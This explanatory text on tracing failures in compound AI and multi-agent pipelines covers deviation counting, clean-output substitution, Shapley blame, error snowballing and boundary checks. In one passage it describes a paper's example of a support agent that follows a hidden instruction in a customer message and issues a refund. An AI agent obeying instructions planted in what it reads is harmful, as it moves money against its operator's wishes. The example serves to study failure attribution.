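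Finding the responsible step is harder with only a log of a failed run and no clean run to compare it with. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test on Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Early errors can be especially hard to find. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports an accuracy of 8% for the agent system Magentic-One when the decisive error came early in the run and 52% when it came late, although two other systems did not show this pattern.

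Part of the difficulty is that some failures have no single responsible step. Newer models probably read logs better, but that doesn't solve this problem. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and classed the official label as uncertain in 14. In some, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In others, a supervising agent gave a bad instruction and another agent carried it out badly. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

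### Counting deviations with SETA

SETA, the method by Chowdhury and D'Souza, counts deviations over many cases:

1. Run the system on an original input and record which components run, with their inputs and outputs.
2. Perturb the input, run the system again and make the same record.
3. Align the two records so that each component's outputs can be compared.
4. Check each component's metamorphic relations. Its score Sᵢ is 1 if they all hold and 0 if any of them fails.
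5. Multiply the component scores to get the system's score S. If S is 0, count the case as a system failure.
6. Calculate how often each component deviates in these failures, and convert the results into shares.

The last step uses two formulas:

FCᵢ = (failures in which Sᵢ = 0) ÷ (all failures)

αᵢ = FCᵢ ÷ Σ FCⱼ

FCᵢ is the failure contribution of component i, and αᵢ is its share of the total, so the shares must add up to 1.

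Because S is a product, a deviation in any component counts as a system failure, even if the final result is right. Suppose noise makes the voice assistant's transcript violate its relations in 150 cases, the query in 60, the passages in 50 and the answer in 40. The recogniser's share of the deviations is 150 ÷ 300, or 0.5. But the answer still satisfied its relations in at least 110 of the recogniser's 150 cases. Testers can reduce this problem by counting only cases in which the final answer became wrong.

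Even then, the shares would not show which component caused a failure. A retriever that receives a different query should return different passages, but SETA counts this as a deviation by the retriever. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores are correlational and that handwritten relations may miss the original error.

SETA was tried on three systems. For the railway vision system, pictures taken from the front of a train were corrupted. The table gives the published shares for four of the ten corruptions listed, with the sums added.

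| Component | Impulse noise | Snow | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Speed-sign classifier | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Main-signal classifier | 0.013 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

The definition requires each column to add up to 1, but none of the ten does. The three classifiers that never ran have a share of 0, so they can't account for the difference. The published algorithm departs from the formula by adding a point when a component executes in only one of the two runs, so a component can gain two points from one case. That doesn't explain the sums either, because the algorithm still divides by the total at the end. The numbers may be some other rate, and they don't work as shares of blame. The detector has the highest number for all ten corruptions, but it is also the only component that runs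 on every picture.

In another experiment, three image classifiers ran in parallel on corrupted photographs. SETA estimated each one's accuracy from how consistent its labels were, and each estimate was within 2 percentage points of the true accuracy. It identified the wrong classifier as the worst, though the two weakest were only 0.16 points apart. The classifiers passed nothing to each other, so this experiment couldn't test whether SETA can trace an error through a chain. The text-recognition experiment treated the whole system as one component. On average across the seven images listed, 61% of the altered versions produced text within two edits of the original.

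None of these experiments put a known fault into a known component to see whether SETA would find it. Yu and colleagues did this for their own method by disabling one agent in a group. Picking the agent whose work had deteriorated most found the disabled one 43% of the time. They then subtracted the deterioration that each agent could have inherited:

rᵥ = Δhᵥ − Σ wᵥᵤ Δhᵤ

Here Δhᵥ is the decline in agent v's work, the sum covers the agents that send it messages, and wᵥᵤ is the estimated share of agent u's decline that passes to v. Picking the agent with the largest r was correct 77% of the time, and false positives fell from 23% to 5%. In a separate test, restoring the chosen agent's original instructions raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the intact system's 32%. However, a disabled agent is a large, constant fault, and occasional mistakes would probably be harder to locate.

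### Replacing an output with its clean version

In the test with milder street noise, the voice assistant's correct answers fell from 344 to 320. To find out which intermediate output carried the harm, the testers kept the noisy recordings but replaced each rewritten query with the one from the clean run, then reran the retriever and the answer writer. In a separate test, they kept the noisy query and replaced only the passages with those from the clean run.

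| Output restored | Correct answers | Net loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | – |
| Rewritten query | 341 | 21 of 24 |
| Retrieved passages | 338 | 18 of 24 |

The two counts add up to 39 recovered answers, but only 24 were lost. They overlap because restoring the query makes the retriever return the same passages as in the clean run, so most of the 18 answers are also among the 21.

The difference of 3 might come from questions like the heater one, where the wrong number reached the answer writer directly through the query. But 3 answers are too few to tell, since repeating the clean run lost 10 correct answers and gained 10 others. Restoring the query gives the answer writer the same inputs as in the clean run, so getting 341 instead of 344 is also ordinary variation. To measure the direct route, the testers could give the clean query to the answer writer alone and leave the noisy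 passages in place.

The 21 recovered answers show that the errors reached the answers through the query, but they don't show that the rewriter caused them. The noise entered earlier, so restoring the transcript should recover about as many. To judge the rewriter, the testers need a person to write the best possible query from the noisy transcript. If that query recovers the answer, a better rewriter could have done so too. If the transcript no longer contains the product's name, the company should look at the recogniser instead.

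A replacement can also create a combination that would never occur in real use, such as a query about an "eater" paired with passages about heaters. And if noise causes the system to send a question to the order database instead of the help pages, the clean run contains no database reply to use as a replacement.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) used human corrections to troubleshoot an image-captioning system. In this system, a visual detector lists words for what is in the image, a language model turns them into 500 candidate captions, and a reranker picks one. The researchers paid people online to correct each component's output for 1,000 images, fed the corrections back into the system and had people judge the new captions.

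| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. The reranker led partly because it runs last, so a good choice there can make up for earlier mistakes. The language model doesn't receive the image, so the workers who corrected its output weren't shown the image either. The full set of corrections and judgements cost $1,850. The gains are probably close to an upper limit, since a real upgrade would rarely match human corrections.

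Ma and colleagues later automated the replacement for agents by having a language model suggest what went wrong, edit the suspected instruction or plan, and rerun the task from there. This turned 18% to 28% of failures into successes in their main tests. Several different edits could each repair the same failure, so a successful edit identifies one way to prevent it, which is more useful to an engineer than a disputed label.

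*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries up to three corrections for each step and counts the step as responsible if any of them turns failure into success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but it reran the later steps only for programming tasks. For mathematics, web questions and medical browsing, a model predicted the outcome instead. With three attempts, a step can also be counted as responsible by chance. If rerunning the unchanged step would lead to success 20% of the time, at least one of three reruns would succeed 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Testers should therefore rerun the original step equally often for comparison.

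### Two disturbances at once

Suppose the company tests very faint street noise and a shorter length limit for the passages in the prompt, first separately and then together. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 400.

| | Normal limit | Shorter limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings | 344 | 336 |
| Faint street noise | 338 | 312 |

The noise alone costs 6 answers and the shorter limit alone costs 8, so 14 would be the expected loss if their effects simply added up. The actual loss is 32. The interaction is the difference between the noise's effect under the shorter limit and its effect under the normal one:

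(312 − 336) − (338 − 344) = −18

This could happen if the noise garbles a product name and moves the right passage from first place to fourth, while the shorter limit leaves room for only three passages. The passage would still be included if only one of these changes were made, so testing one disturbance at a time would miss the problem.

Estimates of interactions are imprecise because they combine the random variation of four runs. If ordinary variation is as large as in the earlier clean rerun, the 95% interval for these 18 answers is roughly 3 to 33. The number of runs also doubles with each added injection point, so testing every combination of five takes 32 runs of the whole question set. Testers can start with pairs that affect the same route, such as the query and the length limit. They should keep the disturbances mild, because two severe disturbances will often make the same questions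 fail and so do less harm together than the sum of their separate effects.

Some systems lack large interactions. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested all 16 combinations of four optional features in a retrieval system. In the largest interaction between two features, one raised the quality score by 0.51 without the other but only 0.27 with it. The remaining effects were close to additive. But these features were meant to help, and faults may combine differently.

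### Dividing the blame

When two disturbances interact, removing one at a time exaggerates the importance of each. Starting from the 312 correct answers with both, removing the noise recovers 24 and restoring the normal limit recovers 26, which makes 50 out of only 32 lost. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each disturbance's effect over every order in which the disturbances could arrive:

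noise: (6 + 24) ÷ 2 = 15

length limit: (8 + 26) ÷ 2 = 17

These add up to 32 and are a fair way to divide the loss, but they don't predict what a repair would achieve. Removing the noise while keeping the shorter limit would recover 24 answers.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies this rule to the steps of an agent. In the paper's example, a support agent reads a customer's message that contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The step that sends the money only carries out a decision made in an earlier step. To find that decision, the method lets the model redo one step, continues the run many times, and measures how much less often the bad result occurs.

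Redoing an early step also means redoing every later one, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero, which is the last point where a new decision could have prevented the failure. For failures that need two mistakes, the method estimates Shapley values instead. In a simulation where two steps had to go wrong together, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those steps and about 0 to an irrelevant one. The values summed to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91. These checks confirm that the calculation works on simulated processes with known causes, but they don't test how well it handles a long run by a real agent.

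The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes another method, C3, which keeps everything before one agent's decision unchanged, samples alternative messages for that agent, and compares the results. Keeping the history fixed avoids some of the confusion about which component is responsible.

### When a better component makes the system worse

Improving the responsible component can make the system's output worse. In the captioning study, correcting the activities in the detector's word list lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%. A drop this small could be due to chance, but individual cases show how a correction can lead to a worse caption. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After people removed "computer" from the list, the language model assigned such a low probability to a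 bear with glasses that it produced a caption about a person instead.

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines a self-defeating improvement as a change that makes one component better by its own measure but makes a later component worse, even after engineers retrain the later one. In one example, two classifiers make opposite errors, and a third model combines their outputs into perfect answers. Correcting one classifier removes information that the third model needs.

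They also found the effect in a system for detecting cars and pedestrians. Its depth model estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the images from two cameras. Retraining this model with a different objective lowered its average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. Yet average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for the system's car detector and from 33.64 to 32.78 for a second one. The retrained model was better at close range but worse at long range, where most of the cars were.

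The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new depth model was better, yet one pedestrian detector's score still fell from 34.42 to 27.64. Its training data included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth model gave the better result (34.20 against 30.53). The right fix for pedestrians was therefore to change the detector's training data, while for cars it was to change what the depth model optimised, a difference that comparing only the final scores would not have revealed.

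Improvements can also overlap. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) measured three changes to a retrieval system separately and predicted a combined improvement of 47% in its ranking score. A full system with all three improved by only 17%, but it also differed from the baseline in other ways, so interaction between the three changes doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Gains in faithfulness, meaning how well the retrieved text supports the answer, did add up, with a predicted improvement of 28% and an actual one of 32%. But extra checks for hallucinations and answer quality lowered faithfulness. In one example, a check triggered a revision that threw out 14 of 15 retrieved passages. The study cost about $5,200, and the researchers estimate that testing all 30,720 combinations would have cost more than $600,000.

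An upgrade that helps with clean input may help less with noisy input. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (Bao, 2026) tested four retrieval systems on the true text of questions and then on transcripts of synthetic speech in several accents. The table shows F1 scores on one of the three question sets, with the Nigerian accent, which the speech recogniser transcribed least accurately.

| Retrieval system | True text | Transcript | Loss | Retention |
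|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple search | 0.617 | 0.513 | 0.104 | 83% |
| Search through a graph of linked names | 0.711 | 0.595 | 0.116 | 84% |
| Graph search, repeated | 0.730 | 0.588 | 0.142 | 81% |

Bao concludes that the more complex systems amplify recognition errors, because the largest loss is 37% greater than the smallest. But much of that difference comes from their higher starting scores, since retention hardly changes, and they still gave better answers than simple search. A more useful result, in the last two rows, is that repeating the graph search helped with true text but slightly lowered the score with transcripts. A company that tested only typed questions might therefore add a step that doesn't help its callers.

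Changes that are safe individually can harm a system when made together. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a self-improving detector of faked medical images that accepted seven individually safe changes in one batch. The balance between its two kinds of error then reversed, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten more rounds of changes didn't restore the earlier balance. Testers should therefore rerun the end-to-end test after each batch of changes as well as after each change.

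### Choosing the parts together

Because components interact, a company may do better to choose a whole combination than to pick the best component for each stage. Lakkaraju, Patra and colleagues (2026), in *Rating Composite AI Models for Robustness Through Probabilistic Planning*, do this for a chain that first may translate a text into another language and back, and then judges whether its mood is positive or negative. They want the result to depend on what the speaker says and not on the speaker's gender. Each choice of component earns

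R = η₁ ATE − η₂ WRS − η₃ DIE − η₄ Cost

The average treatment effect (ATE) measures how much the output changes when the relevant content changes. WRS measures differences between groups, DIE measures how far group membership distorts the estimated effect of the content, and the η values weight the terms. A learning program tries different sequences on random batches of data and keeps those with the highest total. In both tests on real sentiment models, it most often selected TextBlob, a simple word-list method, without the translation step.

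The score rises with the strength of the response to the content, whether or not the response is correct, so a company would need to add a measure of accuracy before using it to choose a product's components. The first of these tests also had only three translation options and five sentiment models, so testers could run all 15 combinations and see every interaction directly. A planner becomes useful when a longer chain has too many combinations to test.

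## Failures that appear only where components meet

Testing components together can also reveal failures that no single component causes. In a boundary failure, every component passes its isolated test, but the assembled system fails because one component's output is unsuitable as input for the next.

This example is invented and separate from the earlier voice assistant figures. A retriever passes its isolated test because the right document is in its top ten for 94% of noisy queries. An answer writer, which receives only the top three documents in the full system, passes its own test because it answers 90% of questions correctly when it has the right document. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the system will answer about 85% of questions correctly under noise, but the actual rate could be lower because the writer doesn't receive the right document when it ranks fourth to tenth.

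| | Clean queries | Noisy queries |
|---|---|---|
| Right document in the top three | 93% | 78% |
| Writer correct when it has the document | 90% | 90% |
| Questions answered correctly | 84% | 70% |

The last row assumes that the writer never answers correctly without the right document. For 16% of noisy queries, that document ranks between fourth and tenth. The retriever's test counts these queries as successes, but the writer never receives the document.

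The company could add a reranker or pass on all ten documents. Passing on all ten would bring success back to about 85% if the writer performed equally well with a longer prompt. The company should also test the retriever on its top three documents. It scores 78% on that test and would probably fail, and the same loss would then count as a retriever failure. Whether a failure counts as a boundary failure therefore depends partly on how the testers specified the isolated tests.

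A low success rate alone doesn't prove a boundary failure. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that agents that get most of their individual tool calls right often fail the whole task. Some of these failures are expected because small error rates add up over many calls. A boundary failure shows up as a success rate lower than the isolated results predict, as in the drop from 85% to 70%.

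### Valid messages with something missing

A message can follow every format rule and still lack information that the next component needs. The tests of messages between agents showed that such losses often cause no error. Testers can find them by comparing what one component sent with what reached the next one's prompt, for example by counting passages or fields. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) also recommends a warning when a prompt fills more than 85% of the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once), because software may silently cut off text that doesn't fit.

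One repair is an agreed format with required fields, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends partly because it gives engineers a fixed place to attach logging and checks. *AgentAsk* (2025) classified 824 errors in handoffs between agents and found that 29.1% involved missing information, 36.8% corrupted intermediate results, 27.3% unclear references, and 6.8% tasks that didn't suit the receiving agent. A format check would mainly catch the missing information, because a required field can still hold a wrong value. *AgentAsk* instead monitors each handoff and asks a brief clarifying question when it detects a problem.

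### Hard decisions and thresholds

Suppose the voice assistant's speech recogniser estimates a 55% chance that the customer said "fifteen" and a 45% chance of "fifty". It outputs only "fifteen", so later components have no record of the uncertainty. If the estimates are accurate, 45% of replies in such cases will be based on the wrong number, even if every later component works correctly.

This kind of failure is likely if wrong answers are more common when an earlier component's two best options were nearly tied. In those cases, the recogniser can pass on both options with their probabilities. If the options lead to different answers, as day 15 and day 50 do, the assistant should ask the customer to confirm which is right. It needn't ask about day 15 and day 16, which lead to the same answer.

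A threshold does more damage when it also decides which components run. One sign of this is that identical inputs take different routes in repeated runs. Nilayam and Nayak found that small changes could flip a category in the output of System P's planner, which could lead to a completely different kind of reply. The team added an intermediate way of composing the reply for borderline cases and changed the planner's prompt to choose the borderline category more often. Repeated runs then took the same route more often, though Nilayam and Nayak give no figures for the improvement.

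### Tests on cleaner inputs than the component receives

Testing a component in isolation can also overstate its accuracy if the test inputs are too clean. Suppose an answer writer is right 90% of the time with tidy passages and 60% of the time with messy ones. If 30% of the passages it receives in service are messy, its accuracy in service is 81%, but a test with only tidy passages will give 90%.

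Nilayam and Nayak call a test faithful if

D(P_live ‖ P_test) < δ

where P_live and P_test are the distributions of the component's inputs in service and in the test. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second distribution departs from the first, and δ is a limit that the testers choose. In practice they used a simpler measure. They took 1,500 runs of System P and calculated the average distance between each component's real outputs and the expected outputs in the test data, where 0 means identical. Since one component's output is another's input, a large gap suggests that the next component's test inputs may be unrealistic.

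| Component | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Message classifier | 0.047 |
| Planner | 0.347 |
| Query rewriter | 0.646 |
| Reply writer | 0.696 |
| Search stage | 0.900 |

The largest gap, 0.900 for the search stage, is the least informative because that stage deliberately retrieves a broad set of documents, while the test data lists only the few relevant ones. Nilayam and Nayak therefore don't treat it as evidence of poor search. The gaps for the rewriter and the reply writer may also include harmless differences in wording. Averages also hide differences between fields. The planner's gaps were 0.03 to 0.16 for the fields that control what runs next, but 0.48 to 0.93 for those that supply context.

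The measure helped the team find a real problem. The search stage, the planner and the reply writer all had unusually high gaps in the fields that refer to documents. This was because a change had raised the number of retrieved documents from 10 to 20, and nobody had updated the test data, which could now cover at most half of each list. The team generated new data because tests with the old data would have made the components look faulty.

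A more direct check is to score a component on both its prepared test inputs and inputs recorded from the running system. If it does much worse on the recorded inputs, they belong in its test set, though the correct answers may need relabelling.

### Errors that look established after a few steps

A wrong number is probably easiest to recognise before other components use it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested this on a chain of four GPT-4o mini agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency without access to the filings. In their example, Boeing's cost of goods sold becomes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a cost increase from the false figure, the writer attributes the increase to supply problems,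 and the reviewer approves the report.

One test inserted 346 wrong numbers into the researcher's output across 140 questions, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two checks then tried to detect each error at every stage: GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without any sources, and a program compared the numbers with reference data.

| Output checked | Detected by GPT-4o | Detected by the program | Detected by either |
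|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that each restatement makes errors harder to detect, and that 23.7% survive unnoticed in the final report. But some of those errors may have dropped out of the text. In a later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, only 60.7% of the wrong numbers were still recognisable at the end. The rest had disappeared or turned into claims such as "costs rose sharply", and the figures don't separate the two. The table therefore probably overstates how many errors restatement hides.

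Better models detect more errors but still miss some. Without sources, detection of errors in the researcher's output ranged from 51.4% with Llama 3 70B to 87.0% with Qwen3.5-397B. Errors in percentages were generally easier to catch than errors in dollar amounts, because a company's costs can be 13% too high and still look plausible.

The later experiment also compared checking after every handoff with checking once at the end. Both methods used a program that compared numbers with reference values. The checks after each handoff passed corrections on to the next agent.

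| | No check | Check at the end | Checks at boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers remaining | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a system's checks matters more than whether it checks at all. Their comparison can't establish this, because the final check could detect errors but not correct them, so it could hardly have reduced the number that remained in the report. A fair comparison would let the final check send the report back for correction. The checks also relied on reference values that a live system usually lacks.

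The quality score was lower partly because, in 87 of 266 interventions, the next agent dropped the wrong number without using the correction, which left a gap in the report. The scoring model also judged only internal consistency, so accuracy did not raise the score.

The first of the three checks caught 75.4% of the wrong numbers, and all three together caught 76.9%. If the checks had missed errors independently, 10.6% of the errors would have passed all three, but 23.1% did, so the later checks mostly missed the same errors as the first. A company that can run only one check should therefore place it right after the numbers first appear.

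In the voice assistant, a simple program could compare the numbers in the rewritten query with those in the transcript. This needs no reference answer and would catch a number that the rewriter changed, but not a "fifty" that the recogniser had already misheard.

### Losing the original task

Sometimes a later component never receives the original task. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) analysed 944 reports from 21 software projects. In one report, a user complained that a team of agents lost its shared context every time the next agent took over.

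Bu and colleagues tested how much re-derivability matters, their term for the extent to which a component can reconstruct what it needs from the original problem. Their pipeline worked through 120 maths problems in four stages, which extracted the facts, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. Each later stage received only the previous stage's output. For every problem, they inserted a false intermediate step with a wrong answer into the first stage's output. They then gave the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages, starting with the second stage. The table gives the number of problems solved when none of the later stages had the original problem and when all three did.

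| Model | No fault | Fault | Fault, problem restored | No fault, problem restored | One direct call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 68 | 25 | 72 | 104 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 | 24 | 69 | 97 | 98 |
| Phi-4 | 100 | 23 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 16 | 44 | 46 | 62 |

Restoring the problem helped all four models under the fault, and most of the gain came from the first stage that received it. With Qwen3-14B, the number solved rose from 25 to 64 when one stage received the problem and to 72 when two did, but restoring it to a third added nothing. Restoring it to one stage used only about 60 extra tokens per problem, in a pipeline that used about 918.

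To test whether the restored problem helped only by making the prompt longer, Bu and colleagues repeated the test with some of the problem's words replaced by blanks. Qwen3-14B solved 23 problems with every word blank, 28 with a quarter of the words visible, 45 with half, 58 with three quarters and 72 with all of them. The other three models also improved as more words became visible. Prompt length differed by no more than about 10% between the fully blank and fully visible versions for any model, so the benefit came from the information in the problem.

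Repairs that left out the original problem helped much less. Adding an inspector agent that did not see the problem rescued no answers for the two Qwen models, while adding one that did see it raised Qwen3-14B from 25 to 98. When there was no fault, an inspector without the problem reduced correct answers by a net 23 for Phi-4 and 16 for Llama. Giving every stage the full message history as well as the restored problem had no detectable benefit under the fault, and it made Llama worse. The history contains the fault, so passing on more of the history also passes on more of the error.

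Restoring the problem can help for reasons other than repairing the fault. With it restored, Qwen3-14B solved 47 more problems when the fault was present and 36 more when it was absent, a difference that could be chance. The pipeline seems to have been losing information that Qwen3-14B needed even without the fault. Phi-4 solved 47 more problems with the fault and gained nothing without it. The fault had no clear effect on Llama.

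Asking the model to solve the problem in a single direct call clearly beat the fault-free pipeline for three of the four models. With the fourth, Phi-4, the pipeline solved 7 more problems than the direct call, which could be chance. A different pipeline with three stages roughly matched the direct call for all four models. Bu and colleagues describe their repair as effectively a single call, because a stage that has the original problem can solve it without help from earlier stages. With Phi-4, replacing the faulty message with an uninformative line raised the number of problems solved from 70 to 95. Before adding safeguards to a pipeline, a company should therefore check whether it needs the pipeline.

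These results come from tests that used small open models without extended reasoning, problems with checkable answers, and one kind of fault. The pipeline also restricted each stage to the previous stage's output, which Bu and colleagues note no widely used framework does by default.

The voice assistant can't become a single call, because it has to search the help pages. But it could pass the transcript to the answer writer along with the rewritten query. If the rewriter dropped the word "opened", the answer writer could still apply the 10% fee. This would not help with words the recogniser had transcribed incorrectly.

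### Whether most failures happen at boundaries

These mechanisms show that boundary failures exist, but not how common they are. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) analysed 150 incidents in multi-component systems. In slides about the study, they state that such systems "fail at boundaries between components, not within them".

In one incident, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new embedding model while queries still went through the old one. The average similarity between queries and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the retriever kept returning the usual number of documents. The answers were fluent but wrong for nine days, until a user complained. Either embedding model could have worked if the company had used it for both the queries and the index.

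Of the 150 incidents, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from a small number of companies. Each had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or trigger an alert to staff. These rules leave out failures that nobody noticed or could explain. Boundary failures may be especially likely to go unnoticed, so the selection could understate their share as well as overstate it.

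The classification is a bigger problem because it has no place for a failure inside a component. For every incident, the two coders recorded "the failing component boundary", and the study groups its 23 types of failure by the boundary where each began. The results therefore couldn't have contradicted the claim. The coders agreed closely after two rounds of resolving differences, but that shows only that they applied the scheme consistently.

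| Category | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | An out-of-date index |
| Generation | 31 | False statements based on noisy documents |
| Tools | 29 | A slow tool that delays other requests |
| Orchestration | 28 | Endless retries |
| Integration | 24 | A wrong data type at a handoff |

Only the integration category, 16% of the total, consists of boundary problems by definition. The true share could be higher, since the mismatched embedding models are a boundary problem but count as a retrieval failure. But other incidents in the first four categories could be faults within one component.

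The reported cause of at least one integration incident is also doubtful. Passing a threshold from Python to TypeScript supposedly changed 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, which made a strict comparison fail and 23% of results disappear. The standard number format in both languages stores these two values identically, so the cause must have been something else.

Other studies define integration failures differently. *Evaluation Blindness* includes invented tool calls and malicious instructions in prompts. Integration and communication accounted for 9.3% of the reports that Rehman and colleagues analysed, or 46% if orchestration and the handling of memory and state are included. Rehman and colleagues excluded reports about single agents, so neither figure is a share of all failures.

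Counting problems only in failed runs can also mislead, because the same problems may be just as common in successful ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates between agents with 500 successful ones.

| Error in the debate | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
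| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching agreement | 51% | 93% |
| Recovering from mistakes | 37% | 94% |

Reasoning errors appeared in about a third of the failed debates, but they were just as common in successful ones, which a study of failures alone would have missed. The comparison supports the view that interaction between agents matters, though part of the difference in recovery follows from the definition of failure, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered. In matched tests, giving agents access to retrieval cut the failure rate on two question sets from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

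Researchers could test the boundary claim by drawing a random sample of failed runs and checking each component's output against its specification, given the input it received. A run would count as a boundary failure only if every component passed. The incidents Paul and Nandy report are good evidence that boundary failures occur and can go unnoticed for days, but they don't show that failures within components are rare.

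### Adding checks at the boundaries

Paul and Nandy also tested five repairs on a system with six components. They injected 23 faults, one for each type of failure in their list, and ran each 100 times with and without each repair.

| Repair | How it works | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed interfaces | Reject data of the wrong type | 92% fewer integration failures | 5–15 ms per boundary |
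| Semantic validators | Check that a value or answer makes sense | Caught 81% of errors that passed format checks | 80–150 ms |
| Quality gates | Check that documents are relevant and support the answer | Caught 73% of silent losses of quality | 120 ms (median) |
| Circuit breakers | Stop calling a component that keeps failing, and use a fallback | Failures reached 0.4 components instead of 3.8 | Under 2 ms |
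| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory and request limits | 28% of requests affected instead of 78% | 18% more peak memory |

With three or more repairs, the average recovery time fell from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes. The comparison system had only basic monitoring and no retries, so the benefit would probably be smaller for a company that already uses retries. The researchers also drew the faults from the list that the repairs were meant to address, and they used only one test system. Faults outside the list might get past these checks more often.

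A check can also introduce a new threshold. One of the quality gates accepted retrieved documents only if their average similarity to the query was above 0.62. It would have caught the index incident, where the average fell to 0.41. But a correctly installed new embedding model may produce lower similarities for good documents too, and the gate would then reject them until someone adjusted the threshold.

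Testers should therefore repeat the noise tests with the checks switched on, and count both the wrong and the correct answers they block. If the voice assistant gets 320 of its 400 questions right under noise, a check that stops 73% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones would block about 58 wrong answers and 16 correct ones.
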